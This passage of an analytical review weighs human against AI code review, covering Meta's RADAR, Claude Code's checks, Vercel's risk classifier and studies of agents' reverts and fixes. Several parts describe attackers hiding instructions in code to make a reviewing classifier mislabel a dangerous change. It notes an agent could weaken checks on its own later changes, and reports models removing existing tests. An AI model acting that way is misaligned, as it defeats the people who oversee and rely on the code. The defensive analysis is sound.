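The remaining premise is about the time review takes. Monperrus cites an estimate that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on it. If a machine has already caught a share m of the faults, a human reviewer can prevent only p × (1 − m) × d × (h × T + c) of harm per change. When the machine catches 90%, human review prevents a tenth as much harm as it would without the machine, but takes just as long. This assumes that the remaining faults are no more harmful than the others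 and no harder for a person to spot.

Monperrus's conclusion is narrower than his title. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code that needs a legally accountable person. An agent would have to approve every other change before it is merged, so a project could accept his whole argument without merging any change before it is reviewed.

He also answers the objection that a model may miss faults by saying that a project can require several models to agree. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults independently, only 4% get past both, but if they share the same blind spots, 20% still do. He recommends specialised models for security. He concedes that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent inside the code, and that nobody has a complete defence against this.

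Allspaw (2026), in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, objects to the structure of the argument, which divides a person's work into functions, shows that a machine can perform each one and concludes that the person is unnecessary. He calls this "the substitution myth" and thinks it leaves out how people combine the functions. When an experienced engineer can't understand a change, that confusion is evidence that the code is too complicated. Reviewers can also notice that something is missing, and they may know that the legal team has just told everyone to stop logging a certain field.

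OpenAI's team partly addresses this by writing such knowledge down in the repository, where agents can find it. But people often don't know which facts will matter until they see the change. As for confusing code, Lopopolo accepts code that doesn't suit human taste if it is correct, maintainable and readable by future agents. That standard is sensible if agents will do all the maintenance, but poor if people have to take over during an emergency.

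### Laycock and Houck on what review is for

Brian Houck, who researches developer productivity at the company DX, and Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, disagreed about this on a conference panel and then in print. Both want engineers to understand their systems but don't want people to inspect everything.

Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, argues that the most valuable product of review is shared understanding. Review teaches junior developers how experienced ones think and gives a team collective ownership of its code. If software grows while its developers understand less of how and why it works, they build up what Houck calls cognitive and intent debt. Houck wants teams to keep changes small and well explained, let AI handle routine checks and save people's attention for decisions that need judgement. This position allows much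 less human review than there is now, on the condition that the reduction "shouldn't reduce the amount we learn from" review.

Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, asks why teams wait until the code is finished to do all this. She wants them to discuss alternatives before building one, learn by working in pairs and design the architecture together, then turn its important constraints into automatic tests. People would review a change only in exceptional cases, such as when it crosses a security boundary or the team lacks confidence in it. Laycock wants engineers to understand "systems, not diffs" and, unlike Monperrus, rejects using an AI agent in place of the human reviewer to make the old process faster.

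Both sides cite research on what review achieves. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, studied teams at Microsoft and found that reviews were less about defects than people expected, and more about sharing knowledge, keeping teammates informed and finding other solutions. Monperrus uses this study to argue that projects lose little protection by dropping human review, while Houck uses it to show what else they would lose. The study supports Houck's account of the benefits, but it doesn't show that review is the best way to get them, and Laycock disputes that it is.

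Laycock's alternative works best when people make the important decisions before coding starts. An agent makes many more decisions while it works, and Lopopolo reports single runs of over six hours, often while the engineers sleep. The team can't use a design session to learn about choices nobody has made yet. Laycock answers that engineers should also share responsibility for running the system, which would expose them to the consequences of those choices. Houck's alternative only works if reviewers have time to think and discuss, and Houck himself says asking developers to review more isn't sustainable.

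There is some evidence that understanding suffers when nobody reads the code. In a passage quoted in exe.dev's *review the reviews*, Willison describes adding whole features without reviewing how they worked and "getting lost in my own projects". Each new feature became harder to reason about. These were his own projects, so the problem didn't come from a lack of conversation with colleagues. Reading the code after the merge might have prevented it as well as reading it before, so his experience is a stronger objection to never reading the code than to reading it later.

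### Repairs by the agent that made the error

Merging first relies on agents to write the fixes as well as the code, and they already write many of them. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed agent pull requests merged into popular GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Of these, 4.5% were followed within 30 days by a pull request that the researchers' checks identified as a direct fix. The same agent opened 69.6% of those fixes. The data don't show who noticed the fault, so some agents may have been following a person's instructions.

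In projects that merged changes from both agents and people, agents' changes also needed more fixing, with 1.62 times the odds of a verified fix (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Agents' faults still do less total harm per merge if a fault in an agent's change does less than about 60% as much harm as one in a person's. Easier repairs can achieve that where most of the harm is the work of writing the fix, but they don't reduce the damage done before anyone notices the fault.

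Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, report less favorable results from 182 projects, using data up to May 2026. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines, compared with 2.7% of human-written lines. People still made more than half of the bug fixes to agents' code. When agents' share of a project's code was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a human commit in the following month was corrective were about 9% higher. Projects that merged more without review also changed their agents' code more often relative to human code, but that result was barely statistically significant and counts every later change, including new features.

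A repair can introduce new faults. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents and found new quality problems in them, mostly poor structure but also some severe bugs. A model that checks its own repair may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the original fault. Martin proposes using different models for review and leaving the requirements to humans, since a wrong specification can lead every model to the same wrong result.

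## The case for machine checks on every change and people by risk

Meta, Vercel and the team behind Anthropic's Claude Code take a position between these two. Machines check every change before it is merged, and a person has to approve only the changes risky enough to justify the wait. The machine checks include tests, which run the code, and machine review, in which an AI model reads the change and reports suspected faults. Each change also gets a risk tier, which determines how many people, if any, must approve it.

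Apache's developers decided for themselves which of their changes could be committed before anyone else read them. A risk-tier system uses fixed rules and a classifier (a program that sorts changes into categories) to make that decision. Apache also expected somebody to read each change afterwards, whereas people may never read a change that a risk-tier system rates as low-risk.

The arrangement makes sense only if a small share of changes causes most of the harm and a machine can identify those changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a risk model that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose people read the flagged changes carefully and notice 60% of the faults in them. They then stop 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the incidents. Reading every change with the same care would stop 60%, but reviewers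 would have ten times as much to read. If they tire and notice only 10% of faults, they stop 10% of the incidents. Reading only the flagged changes therefore stops more incidents unless reviewers can notice more than 36% of faults when they read everything. Its weakness is that only tests and machine review can stop the 40% of harmful changes that the risk model misses.

### Meta's RADAR

Meta built RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) when agents were producing changes faster than its engineers could review them. Meta calls a proposed change a "diff" and merging it "landing". RADAR lands some diffs automatically and sends the rest to people.

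The system first separates diffs that people wrote from diffs that software wrote, then checks whether the source of each diff is eligible. Some software sources are codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit across many files. If a codemod follows fixed rules, Meta approves it once and accepts all its diffs, but if it uses a language model to write the edits, each diff has to pass the later stages.

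RACER is Meta's agent for routine work such as removing dead code. It works from runbooks, stored prompts for one type of job, and Meta judges each runbook on its own record. Over the previous 60 days, the runbook must have caused no production incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by people, and landed enough diffs for its record to be meaningful. Meta also caps each runbook's daily diffs, with limits ranging from 10 to 2,000, and permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents.

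Static rules then exclude open-source code, code that falls under financial-reporting law and anything that needs extra reviewers. The remaining diffs get a Diff Risk Score, a machine-learned estimate of how likely a diff is to cause a production incident. Meta sets the threshold as a percentile, so at P20 only the safest 20% of diffs pass.

A language model then reads the diff. It looks for kinds of change that Meta considers safe, such as formatting, added tests or dead-code removal, and for warning signs such as a logic error, a security hole or a change that would take a lot of effort to review. It accepts the diff only if every part falls into a safe category and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. The diff must also pass deterministic checks, which give the same answer every time. An agent's diff lands after a set delay, during which a person can reject it. A diff that fails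 at any stage goes to a human reviewer.

| Source of the diff | What Meta requires of the source | Usual risk threshold | Does a model read each diff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | Approval of the codemod itself | None | No |
| Codemod that uses a model | Review of its configuration | Safest 20% | Yes |
| RACER runbook | A good 60-day record | Safest 20%, or 50% for runbooks on an approved list | Yes |
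| Person | An eligible role and an on-call rotation | Safest 5% | Yes |

Parts of the company can set their own thresholds. One part has loosened its threshold for software-written diffs so much that the score effectively blocks nothing, and that part relies on the model's reading instead.

When a person's diff passes RADAR's machine check, the author can land it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards, which is commit-then-review with an automated check added first. A stricter check can then waive the later review. Agents' diffs can't be landed first and reviewed later, so each one either gets a person's review before landing or needs no human review. Meta has therefore reserved review after the merge for authors who belong to an on-call rotation and can be woken up if something breaks.

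RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them, handling as many as 25,000 in a day. Adams and colleagues report that the diffs it reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other diffs. In a loosely worded footnote, they seem to add that experts examined every incident and found none that a human reviewer would have caught.

Selection must explain much of both gaps, because RADAR exists to pick out safe diffs. In the example of a model that flags 10% of changes, a flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, whoever reviews them. Adams and colleagues also divide by the number of diffs that RADAR reviewed, although it landed only 62% of those. If all the reverts and incidents came from diffs that RADAR landed, and the comparison rates cover only landed diffs, the ratios would rise to about a half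 and a thirty-first, which are still low. They show that Meta can find a large pool of changes that rarely go wrong, but not whether human review would have made that pool safer.

### Loosening the threshold

The risk threshold controls how many diffs RADAR can land. P25 admits the quarter of diffs with the lowest predicted risk, and P50 admits the lowest half. Whether loosening the threshold from P25 to P50 is safe depends on how often diffs between the 25th and 50th percentiles go wrong.

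After Meta moved a threshold from P25 to P50, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible diffs. Adams and colleagues conclude that the new threshold let more diffs through without making them less safe. However, they don't publish the earlier approval rate. They also report reverts and incidents only for all 535,000 diffs together, so a bad result among the newly admitted diffs could easily go unnoticed.

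Their figure for speed can't be right as stated. They report that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a diff to closing it by "over 330%", compared with diffs that people reviewed, but a reduction of 100% would already bring the time to zero. The paper doesn't give the underlying times. If human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer than RADAR's, the real reduction was about 77%, and if they took 3.3 times as long, it was about 70%. They also report that the median time diffs spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower. Both comparisons are between easy diffs and a mixture of easy and hard ones.

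Adams and colleagues also considered what engineers stop learning when a machine reviews code for them, which is Houck's concern. They think the benefits outweigh this loss for now, because the diffs RADAR handles are unlike those people usually review, but say this could change as it handles more.

### The Claude Code team

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Wang describes the checks that a typical change goes through:

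1. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter, which flags suspicious or untidy code. A second agent reads the change in a fresh session.
2. Required automated checks cover tests on several platforms, building and packaging. A failure blocks the merge.
3. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and the findings that survive appear in order of severity. A separate pass looks for security problems. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
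4. A classifier sets the tier, which requires approval from no person, one or two.
5. A merge queue applies the change to the latest main version and runs the checks again.
6. The change goes out behind a switch, first to Anthropic's employees and then gradually to everyone else. The author and the on-call engineer watch for trouble and can turn the switch off, merge a fix or revert.

Changes to some parts of the code always need human review, whatever the classifier's answer. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary on the process, lists billing, the updater for users' installations and the files that configure the automated checks. If those configuration files were exempt, an agent could weaken the checks that its own later changes have to pass. The team also never counts an agent's approval as a person's.

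The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, and that person can be the author. A change can therefore meet the goal without independent human review. To check whether it is saving people's time, the team tracks how many human approvals and comments each pull request gets and how long each one waits for a person. It also tracks reverts and incidents, because repairs could take up the time saved on review.

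The machine reviewer also needs maintenance. According to paddo, the team turns every past incident into a test case and adopts a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if it raises the reviewer's score on those cases. After one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, the team limited the reviewer to three rounds, after which the author has to rethink the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that a reviewer had been spending most of its effort on code that predated the change.

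Between June and September 2026, the number of pull requests the team merged more than doubled, and the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. That is a good result for a team that was reading less of its code. Wang gives only percentages, though, so the number of reverts may still have risen. For example, a team that had 20 reverts in 1,000 merges would have 24 in 2,000 merges if the share it reverted fell by 40%.

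Anthropic sells this kind of process, so it benefits from favorable figures. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced the machine reviewer to customers and reported that the share of the company's own pull requests that received substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%. At that point, the product left approval to people. By November, customers could also try a beta agent that helps with approvals, according to Osmani's *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (2026).

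A project that uses the approvals product writes a policy file with rules for different parts of its code, which might require two people for billing and one for test data. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the product's documentation, lists several ways a policy can require less than it appears to. The approval check blocks nothing until the project makes it required on GitHub. If a rule asks for one person, the author can be that person, and if it asks for none, an agent's change can merge without anyone having seen it. Claude can even approve a change that no person or machine has reviewed, because a rule that lets Claude approve doesn't start a review. The documentation explains how to avoid this, but a project that wants machine checks on every change has to configure them.

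### Vercel

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a simpler, two-tier system. Vercel hosts websites and sells tools for building them. The repository holds its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and customer dashboards, and receives more than 400 pull requests a week. A person used to approve every one. More than half of those approvals came without a comment, and 18% of them came in under five minutes.

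Vercel had Google's Gemini model label each pull request as high or low risk based on its title, description and code. High risk covers authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. Low risk covers styling, documentation, tests, restructuring and features that are switched off. The model must quote lines from the change before labeling it, so that the label is based on the code and not the title. Regardless of the model's label, any change to 100 or more files is high risk, and changes to files with designated owners always need a person's approval.

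The company introduced the system in three phases. For about three weeks the labels had no effect while engineers compared them with their own judgement and adjusted the prompt. Then the agent posted its reasoning on each pull request, with a link for reporting mistakes. In the last phase it approved low-risk changes, though authors could still ask for a human review. Vercel had decided in advance to stop if the revert rate tripled to 5.1%, if the rate at which it rolled back its live site tripled, or if the team turned against the idea. The revert limit was generous, since it would have allowed 34 reverts among the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review.

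Vercel reverted none of the 671. It reverted two of the 513 low-risk changes that people had reviewed. The average time to merge across the repository fell from 29 hours to 10.9. The median was only 2.3 hours for reviewed changes and half an hour for the others, so much of the drop in the average came from a minority of changes that used to wait for days.

Vercel didn't assign low-risk changes to the two groups at random. People reviewed the 513 voluntarily, and authors may have asked for a review when they felt unsure. There were also only two reverts. If they had fallen at random among all 1,184 changes, both would have landed in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. Still, skipping review is unlikely to have led to a large number of reverts. Vercel calculates that the true revert rate for unreviewed changes is probably below 0.6%.

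One change caused an incident that led to a rollback. The classifier had labelled it high risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it. Sending a risky change to a person helps only if that person notices the fault, and Vercel's reviewers were not obviously more careful after the switch. They approved 11.9% of high-risk changes without real scrutiny, against 12.4% before. But they got to large high-risk changes in 9 hours instead of 24.7, and the share of high-risk changes on which they raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. That rise may be due to the freed time, to the reasons for the risk that the agent's comment by then included, or to both.

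The classifier labels 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes high risk. The other 8% of security changes get the low-risk label, although some of those may be harmless or touch files that require human review anyway. An attacker could also try to hide instructions to the classifier inside a change, so Vercel removes invisible characters from the text, gives the classifier no tools and lets it return only the two labels. If it doesn't return a valid label, a person reviews the change. Changes by unfamiliar authors never get automatic approval.

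An attacker would try to get a dangerous change labelled low risk, so Vercel understates the worst outcome of a successful attack when it describes it as one low-risk change merging without review. Vercel cites research in which attackers got past twelve published defences between 71% and 100% of the time. The fixed rules about owned files and unfamiliar authors are better protection because the wording inside a change can't affect how they apply.

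### What the companies' figures leave open

Before-and-after figures can't separate the effect of the new review rule from the effects of everything else that changed in the same months. While the Claude Code team's revert rate fell, the team was also improving its reviewer and making mistakes easier to undo. If its agents also began splitting the same work into smaller pull requests, the number of merges would rise and the share reverted could fall without the code getting better. Wang's headline figures don't include the size of the changes.

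Counting reverts also misses some faults. The Claude Code team sometimes merges a fix instead of reverting, and the revert rate doesn't include those fixes. A fuller count would include follow-up fixes like those that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues tracked. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta's engineers may repair a fault without recording an incident and may revert a change only as a precaution. Reverts also don't capture security holes that nobody has found or duplicated functions that work.

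Companies whose trials went badly also have less reason to write about them. A more informative test would randomly assign some of the changes that the classifier rates low risk to careful human reviewers and count the serious faults they find. This would measure what is lost by not having people review the other low-risk changes. Adams and colleagues say that Meta didn't assign diffs at random.

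### When a model reviews its own kind

In the Claude Code team's process, as paddo points out, the agents that look for bugs, vote on them and check security are all Claude, and Claude also wrote most of the code. If Claude tends to overlook some kind of fault, more copies of Claude may overlook it too. The voters only decide which findings to keep, so they can remove a false alarm but can't add a bug that no agent reported.

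paddo tests models by replaying past changes to a real codebase. On one change, a Claude model failed the same two tests in all four attempts, while a Gemini model passed them every time. paddo therefore has a model from another company review changes after Claude has. Logs from 20 September to 27 October 2026 contain 51 cases where the other model reviewed a change after Claude. It found at least one real bug in 45 of them and a serious one in 29. The bugs included a refund that the program could count twice and a file path that let one user read another's files.

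These numbers are rough, as paddo says. Claude reviewed at only medium effort. Developers sometimes added commits between the two reviews, so some of the bugs were new rather than missed. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 cases, and the 44 serious bugs come from only about ten changes. A small model extracted the counts from the review reports, and paddo checked only some of them. Claude also decided which findings were real, and rejected about a quarter. More fundamentally, any second review may find something the first one missed, and the logs don't show what a second review by Claude would have found.

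Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, ran that comparison on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the advantage may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model. A cheap model from another company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

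Song also found that, of the errors at least one of two reviewers caught, both caught 52.2% when they were the same model and between 37% and 46% when they were different models. Reviewers using the same model thus partly share blind spots, and different models do so to a lesser degree. This weakens Monperrus's proposal to require several models to agree, which works best when their misses are independent. Even the mixed pair in Song's experiment missed 43% of the planted errors, though newer models probably miss fewer.

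A different reviewer can also make code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and had each model review its own solutions and the other's. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a final program, either the original or a corrected one.

| Author of the solution | Correct without review | After review by Claude | After review by GPT-5.5 |
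|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's wrong solutions and broke 13 that had been right. It improved its own solutions considerably, so it did not have all the same blind spots when reviewing as when writing. On these problems, the reviewer's ability mattered more than whether it came from a different company. The study also fits the "systematic overcorrection" that *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes in models judging whether code meets its requirements.

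The companies' processes limit this kind of damage. A reviewer that only reports problems can't break working code directly, and the tests run again after any fix. False findings still waste time, and an author who trusts them may introduce a new bug. A sensible setup would add a second model about as capable as the first and check each of its findings before acting on it, as paddo does. A person would still need to review the changes where a fault missed by both models would be serious.

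### Review agents on GitHub

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) appears to offer direct evidence against relying on machine review. Chowdhury and colleagues studied agents' pull requests in the AIDev collection, which Duma and colleagues also used. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 pull requests that only review agents had commented on, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that review agents should assist human reviewers, not replace them.

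The comparison covers only pull requests on which reviewers had commented without formally approving the change or asking for revisions. It is also weak evidence of how well the machines reviewed. When a person comments on a pull request, they have shown some interest in it, and the project has someone available to merge it. The maintainers may never have looked at a pull request with comments only from machines. Consistent with this, 19.9% of the machine-reviewed pull requests were still open, compared with 10.0% of those that people had reviewed. Chowdhury and colleagues note that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

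To find out whether poor comments were to blame, they examined the 98 machine-reviewed pull requests that were closed without merging. In 60.2% of these, at most 30% of the comments dealt with serious matters such as crashes, security or design. That suggests a lot of noise, but they didn't examine the comments on merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy. A low merge rate also doesn't show that a reviewer is unreliable, because the rate would fall too if the reviewer correctly flagged bad changes, leading projects to reject them.

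## Whether an agent can earn a committer's trust

Risk tiers classify each change separately. Apache and similar projects instead judged the person making the changes, and some teams would like to judge an agent the same way once it has performed well for long enough.

A committer's record is evidence about their next change because they still have the skill that produced the earlier code and the knowledge of the project they gained while doing the work. Their character is also fairly stable, so someone who tests carefully and admits doubts this year will probably do so next year. Some agents now have thousands of public merged changes, but it isn't obvious that the same things carry over for them.

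### Reverts and follow-up fixes

Skill is the easiest of these to check. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, tracked 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days each. Reverts followed 11.5% of human pull requests, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. Kraishan concludes that treating AI-generated code as a single category hides the differences that matter to maintainers.

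The pull requests come from the AIDev collection and date from December 2024 to July 2025. For each one, Kraishan looked for signs of a revert in the messages of later commits to the file it had changed most. This method misses bad code that developers rewrite without mentioning a revert. It may also count reverts of other changes to the same file, which would help explain why the rates are so high. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) studied individual commits instead of pull requests. They found that projects reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human commits. In a separate comparison, projects reverted 1.4% of commits by OpenHands, an open-source agent, and 1.0% of human commits.

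The good result for Codex is less certain than it looks. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 projects that together also had 9,750 agent pull requests. But the Codex revert rate is based on 17,756 pull requests, so at least 8,000 of those came from projects with no human baseline. If those projects are less active, they would have fewer reverts whoever wrote the code. People also choose which agent gets which task, and nobody knows how much of the gap between Codex and Devin comes from that choice.

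Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who estimated that the odds of a follow-up fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges as for people's, used a more direct method. They looked for a later pull request that was labelled as a fix, was merged within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files. Two people classified a sample of 50 pairs by whether the later pull request really repaired the earlier change, and a language model classified the rest. One of the two people then rechecked a sample of the model's labels and found that 90% of the fixes it had identified were genuine. Over the same months, 3.7% of agents' merges and 2.3% of people's needed such a fix. Half of these fixes came in the first week.

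Both groups started from AIDev, yet they rank the agents differently:

| Agent | Followed by a revert within 90 days (Kraishan) | Followed by a verified fix within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% of 17,756 | 5.5% of 2,049 |
| Devin | 14.5% of 2,185 | 3.7% of 1,519 |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% of 2,094 | 3.5% of 721 |
| Cursor | 11.4% of 946 | 5.2% of 153 |
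| Claude Code | 10.5% of 267 | 3.2% of 63 |

Codex has the best record on reverts and the worst on fixes. Perhaps its users prefer to repair bad changes while Devin's users remove them, or perhaps the projects differ. Either way, a team's choice of agent would depend on which of the two records it used.

A third study of AIDev pull requests found hardly any difference between agents and people in how often their merged pull requests introduced bugs. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, taking equal numbers from each project and period. It traced later bug fixes back to the commits that had last changed the repaired lines. Agents' pull requests contained such commits slightly less often than people's, but the difference was statistically significant in only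 one of four periods and negligible in size. The agents' rate also fell over time, which Mazloomzadeh and colleagues think may reflect better models or more experienced reviewers. The rate could also have fallen because there was less time to find bugs in later changes before data collection ended in November 2025.

I would give the follow-up fixes the most weight because they were checked one by one and compared within projects, though there were only 169.

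The fixes suggest that agents' merged changes in 2025 needed repair somewhat more often than people's, but that the difference in skill is too small by itself to rule out trusting agents. Xia and Miller's newer data suggest the same.

An agent's record of merged changes also reflects people's work. Reviewers had already rejected many of the worst changes. According to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), projects merged 82.6% of Codex's pull requests but only 43.0% of Copilot's. People also helped with the merged changes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues examined merged pull requests by the four agents that mark their commits, and could attribute every commit to an agent in only 54.1% of them. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on a manual inspection of 717 agent pull requests, warns for similar reasons that merge outcomes reflect a project's workflow as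 well as an agent's ability.

The human baseline is also lower than the standard for committers, because it covers people in general, including newcomers whom no project would allow to merge unreviewed code. An agent that matches this baseline has shown only that it can contribute.

### Knowledge of the project

A committer remembers a project's history, such as why the last attempt to shorten a timeout failed. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* describes a coding agent as a productive contributor with "zero context about your incident history". A team can write some of that history down, as OpenAI's team does, but the agent doesn't learn it just by doing the work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues add that when a person leaves, experienced colleagues usually take over the code, but when an agent writes and repairs its own code, there is no experienced colleague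 to take over.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested what happens when an agent works on a project unsupervised for a while. It built 280 chains of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handled each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code it had left after the previous request. Hidden tests checked the result, but the agent was never told whether it had passed.

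Ten models completed about 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of the chains of requests. The drop is not very surprising, because a worker who succeeds 95% of the time and never repairs a mistake would complete 20 requests in a row only 36% of the time. More importantly, agents did worse after an undetected mistake. They did almost equally well on their own code and the original developers' code when it had passed its tests. When their own code contained an undetected mistake, they failed the next request 9 to 19 percentage points more often than they failed the same request on the developers' code. In 23% to 43% of attempts, agents handling a later request broke something that had worked, usually their own earlier work.

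This matters for any project that wants to move an agent from approval before merge to commit-then-review. Under approval, reviewers catch some mistakes before the agent builds on them, so the agent earns its record on cleaner code than it will have after the move. A good record under approval therefore overstates how well the agent will do when review comes later. People build on their own mistakes too, and Cuadron and Gupta didn't test people. An agent that kept notes between requests might do better. A project can measure the effect only by letting the agent merge before review in some part of the code where mistakes do little harm.

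### The same name on a different agent

A fixed agent has very regular habits, which are some evidence of its character. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analysed 143,209 recorded runs by 125 agent configurations. A configuration is a model together with its settings and its harness (the program that gives the model its tools and instructions). They summarised each configuration by eight measures, such as how often it read files, ran tests or inspected its own changes before finishing. Using a configuration's habits in one half of the projects, they could identify it among 111 configurations in the other half 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% by guessing. The agents hadn't all done the same tasks, which may have made this easier.

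Those habits depend on the agent's whole configuration, though, and a single setting can change them. Checking work before submitting it is the kind of habit that earns a committer trust. With Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, the agent inspected its changes after its last edit in 12.7% of runs at the lowest effort setting and 66.8% at the highest.

New versions can also gain or lose particular habits. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) gives two examples from Anthropic's models:

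- When asked to work with Rust code that contained tests, Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 left the tests out. Opus 4.6 preserved all 28.
- Claude Haiku 3 preserved every test embedded in the documentation of Python code, Haiku 3.5 removed every one, and Haiku 4.5 preserved them all again.

A project that trusted Haiku 3 with its tests would have been wrong to trust Haiku 3.5 with them, even if the newer model was better at most other things. Most new models are better overall than the ones they replace, but a project can still be worse off if it relied on a behavior that got worse.

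An agent's behavior can change even when its model doesn't. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code in 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting and announced the change in the product. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour, so the agent kept working with less and less memory of why it had made its choices. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which reduced coding quality. Anthropic had undone all three changes by 20 April. The bug got past human and automated review and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic's evaluations didn't at first reproduce the problems users reported. A project that recorded only the model's name would have counted work from before, during and after these changes as a single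 track record.

Some projects may not record even that much. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document asked contributors to add a tag naming the agent and the model version. In July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed replacing both with the word "LLM". He complained that the tags were free advertising for AI companies and asked what anyone gained from such detail (Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*). Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, signed off on the revised version (Brauner's *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (2026)).

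One answer to Brauner is that nobody can judge a model version by its record if the record doesn't identify the version. But Brauner also points out that most people outside the core group don't disclose their use of AI, so the record would have been incomplete even with the tags. A company that runs its own agents can log the version and settings automatically, so trust based on a version's record is more practical there than in an open project that accepts changes from strangers.

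The public figures on reverts and fixes have the same problem. They cover agents up to mid-2025, and the companies have since replaced the models behind them several times. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) recommends repeating such studies regularly as agents change. Until someone does, Codex's 6.1% is weak evidence about the Codex a team would use today.

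### One fault in many projects

A careless human committer harms the few projects they work on. Khosravani and Mockus found commits by Claude Code in 17,295 projects as of late 2025, so a recurring flaw in one model version could cause problems in thousands of projects in the same week.

Suppose 1,000 projects each have a 1% chance per year of merging a serious fault. If the faults are independent, about ten projects merge one in a typical year. If every project uses the same model and they all merge faults at the same time, most years have none, and one year in a hundred has 1,000. The average is the same, but until the bad year every project has a clean record, and 1,000 clean records are no better evidence that the model is reliable than one. Real agents fall between these two cases because projects give them different tasks and instructions.

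Some evidence suggests that different models tend to fail on the same tasks. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, all ten models failed 16% of the chains on the first attempt, and all ten completed another 16%. If the models had failed independently, fewer than one of the 280 chains would have fallen into either group. Much of this overlap must be because some requests are harder for anyone, including people, so it doesn't prove that the models share a weakness that people lack. But it does mean that switching models often won't make a difficult change succeed. Reviewer models likewise miss some of the same problems.

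One advantage of shared faults is that somebody only has to discover them once. When a project finds that a model version mishandles a certain kind of code, every other project can search for the same mistake, whereas a person's mistakes rarely give anyone else a reason to look.

### Text from outsiders

An agent's actions depend on the text in its prompt, some of which strangers may have written. GitHub warns that bug reports, pull request descriptions and commit messages can end up in the same prompt as the project's own instructions. A model may then treat a stranger's words as directions. GitHub recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible and requiring a person's approval before they do anything that affects live systems.

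An agent's record is poor evidence of how it handles text written to mislead it, because its past changes may all have started from tasks that the team wrote. An attacker who does mislead the agent also benefits from the trust its good record has earned. A project should therefore treat an agent that reads text from the public differently from one that reads only what the team has written, even if both run on the same model.

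### The xz backdoor and the case for testing

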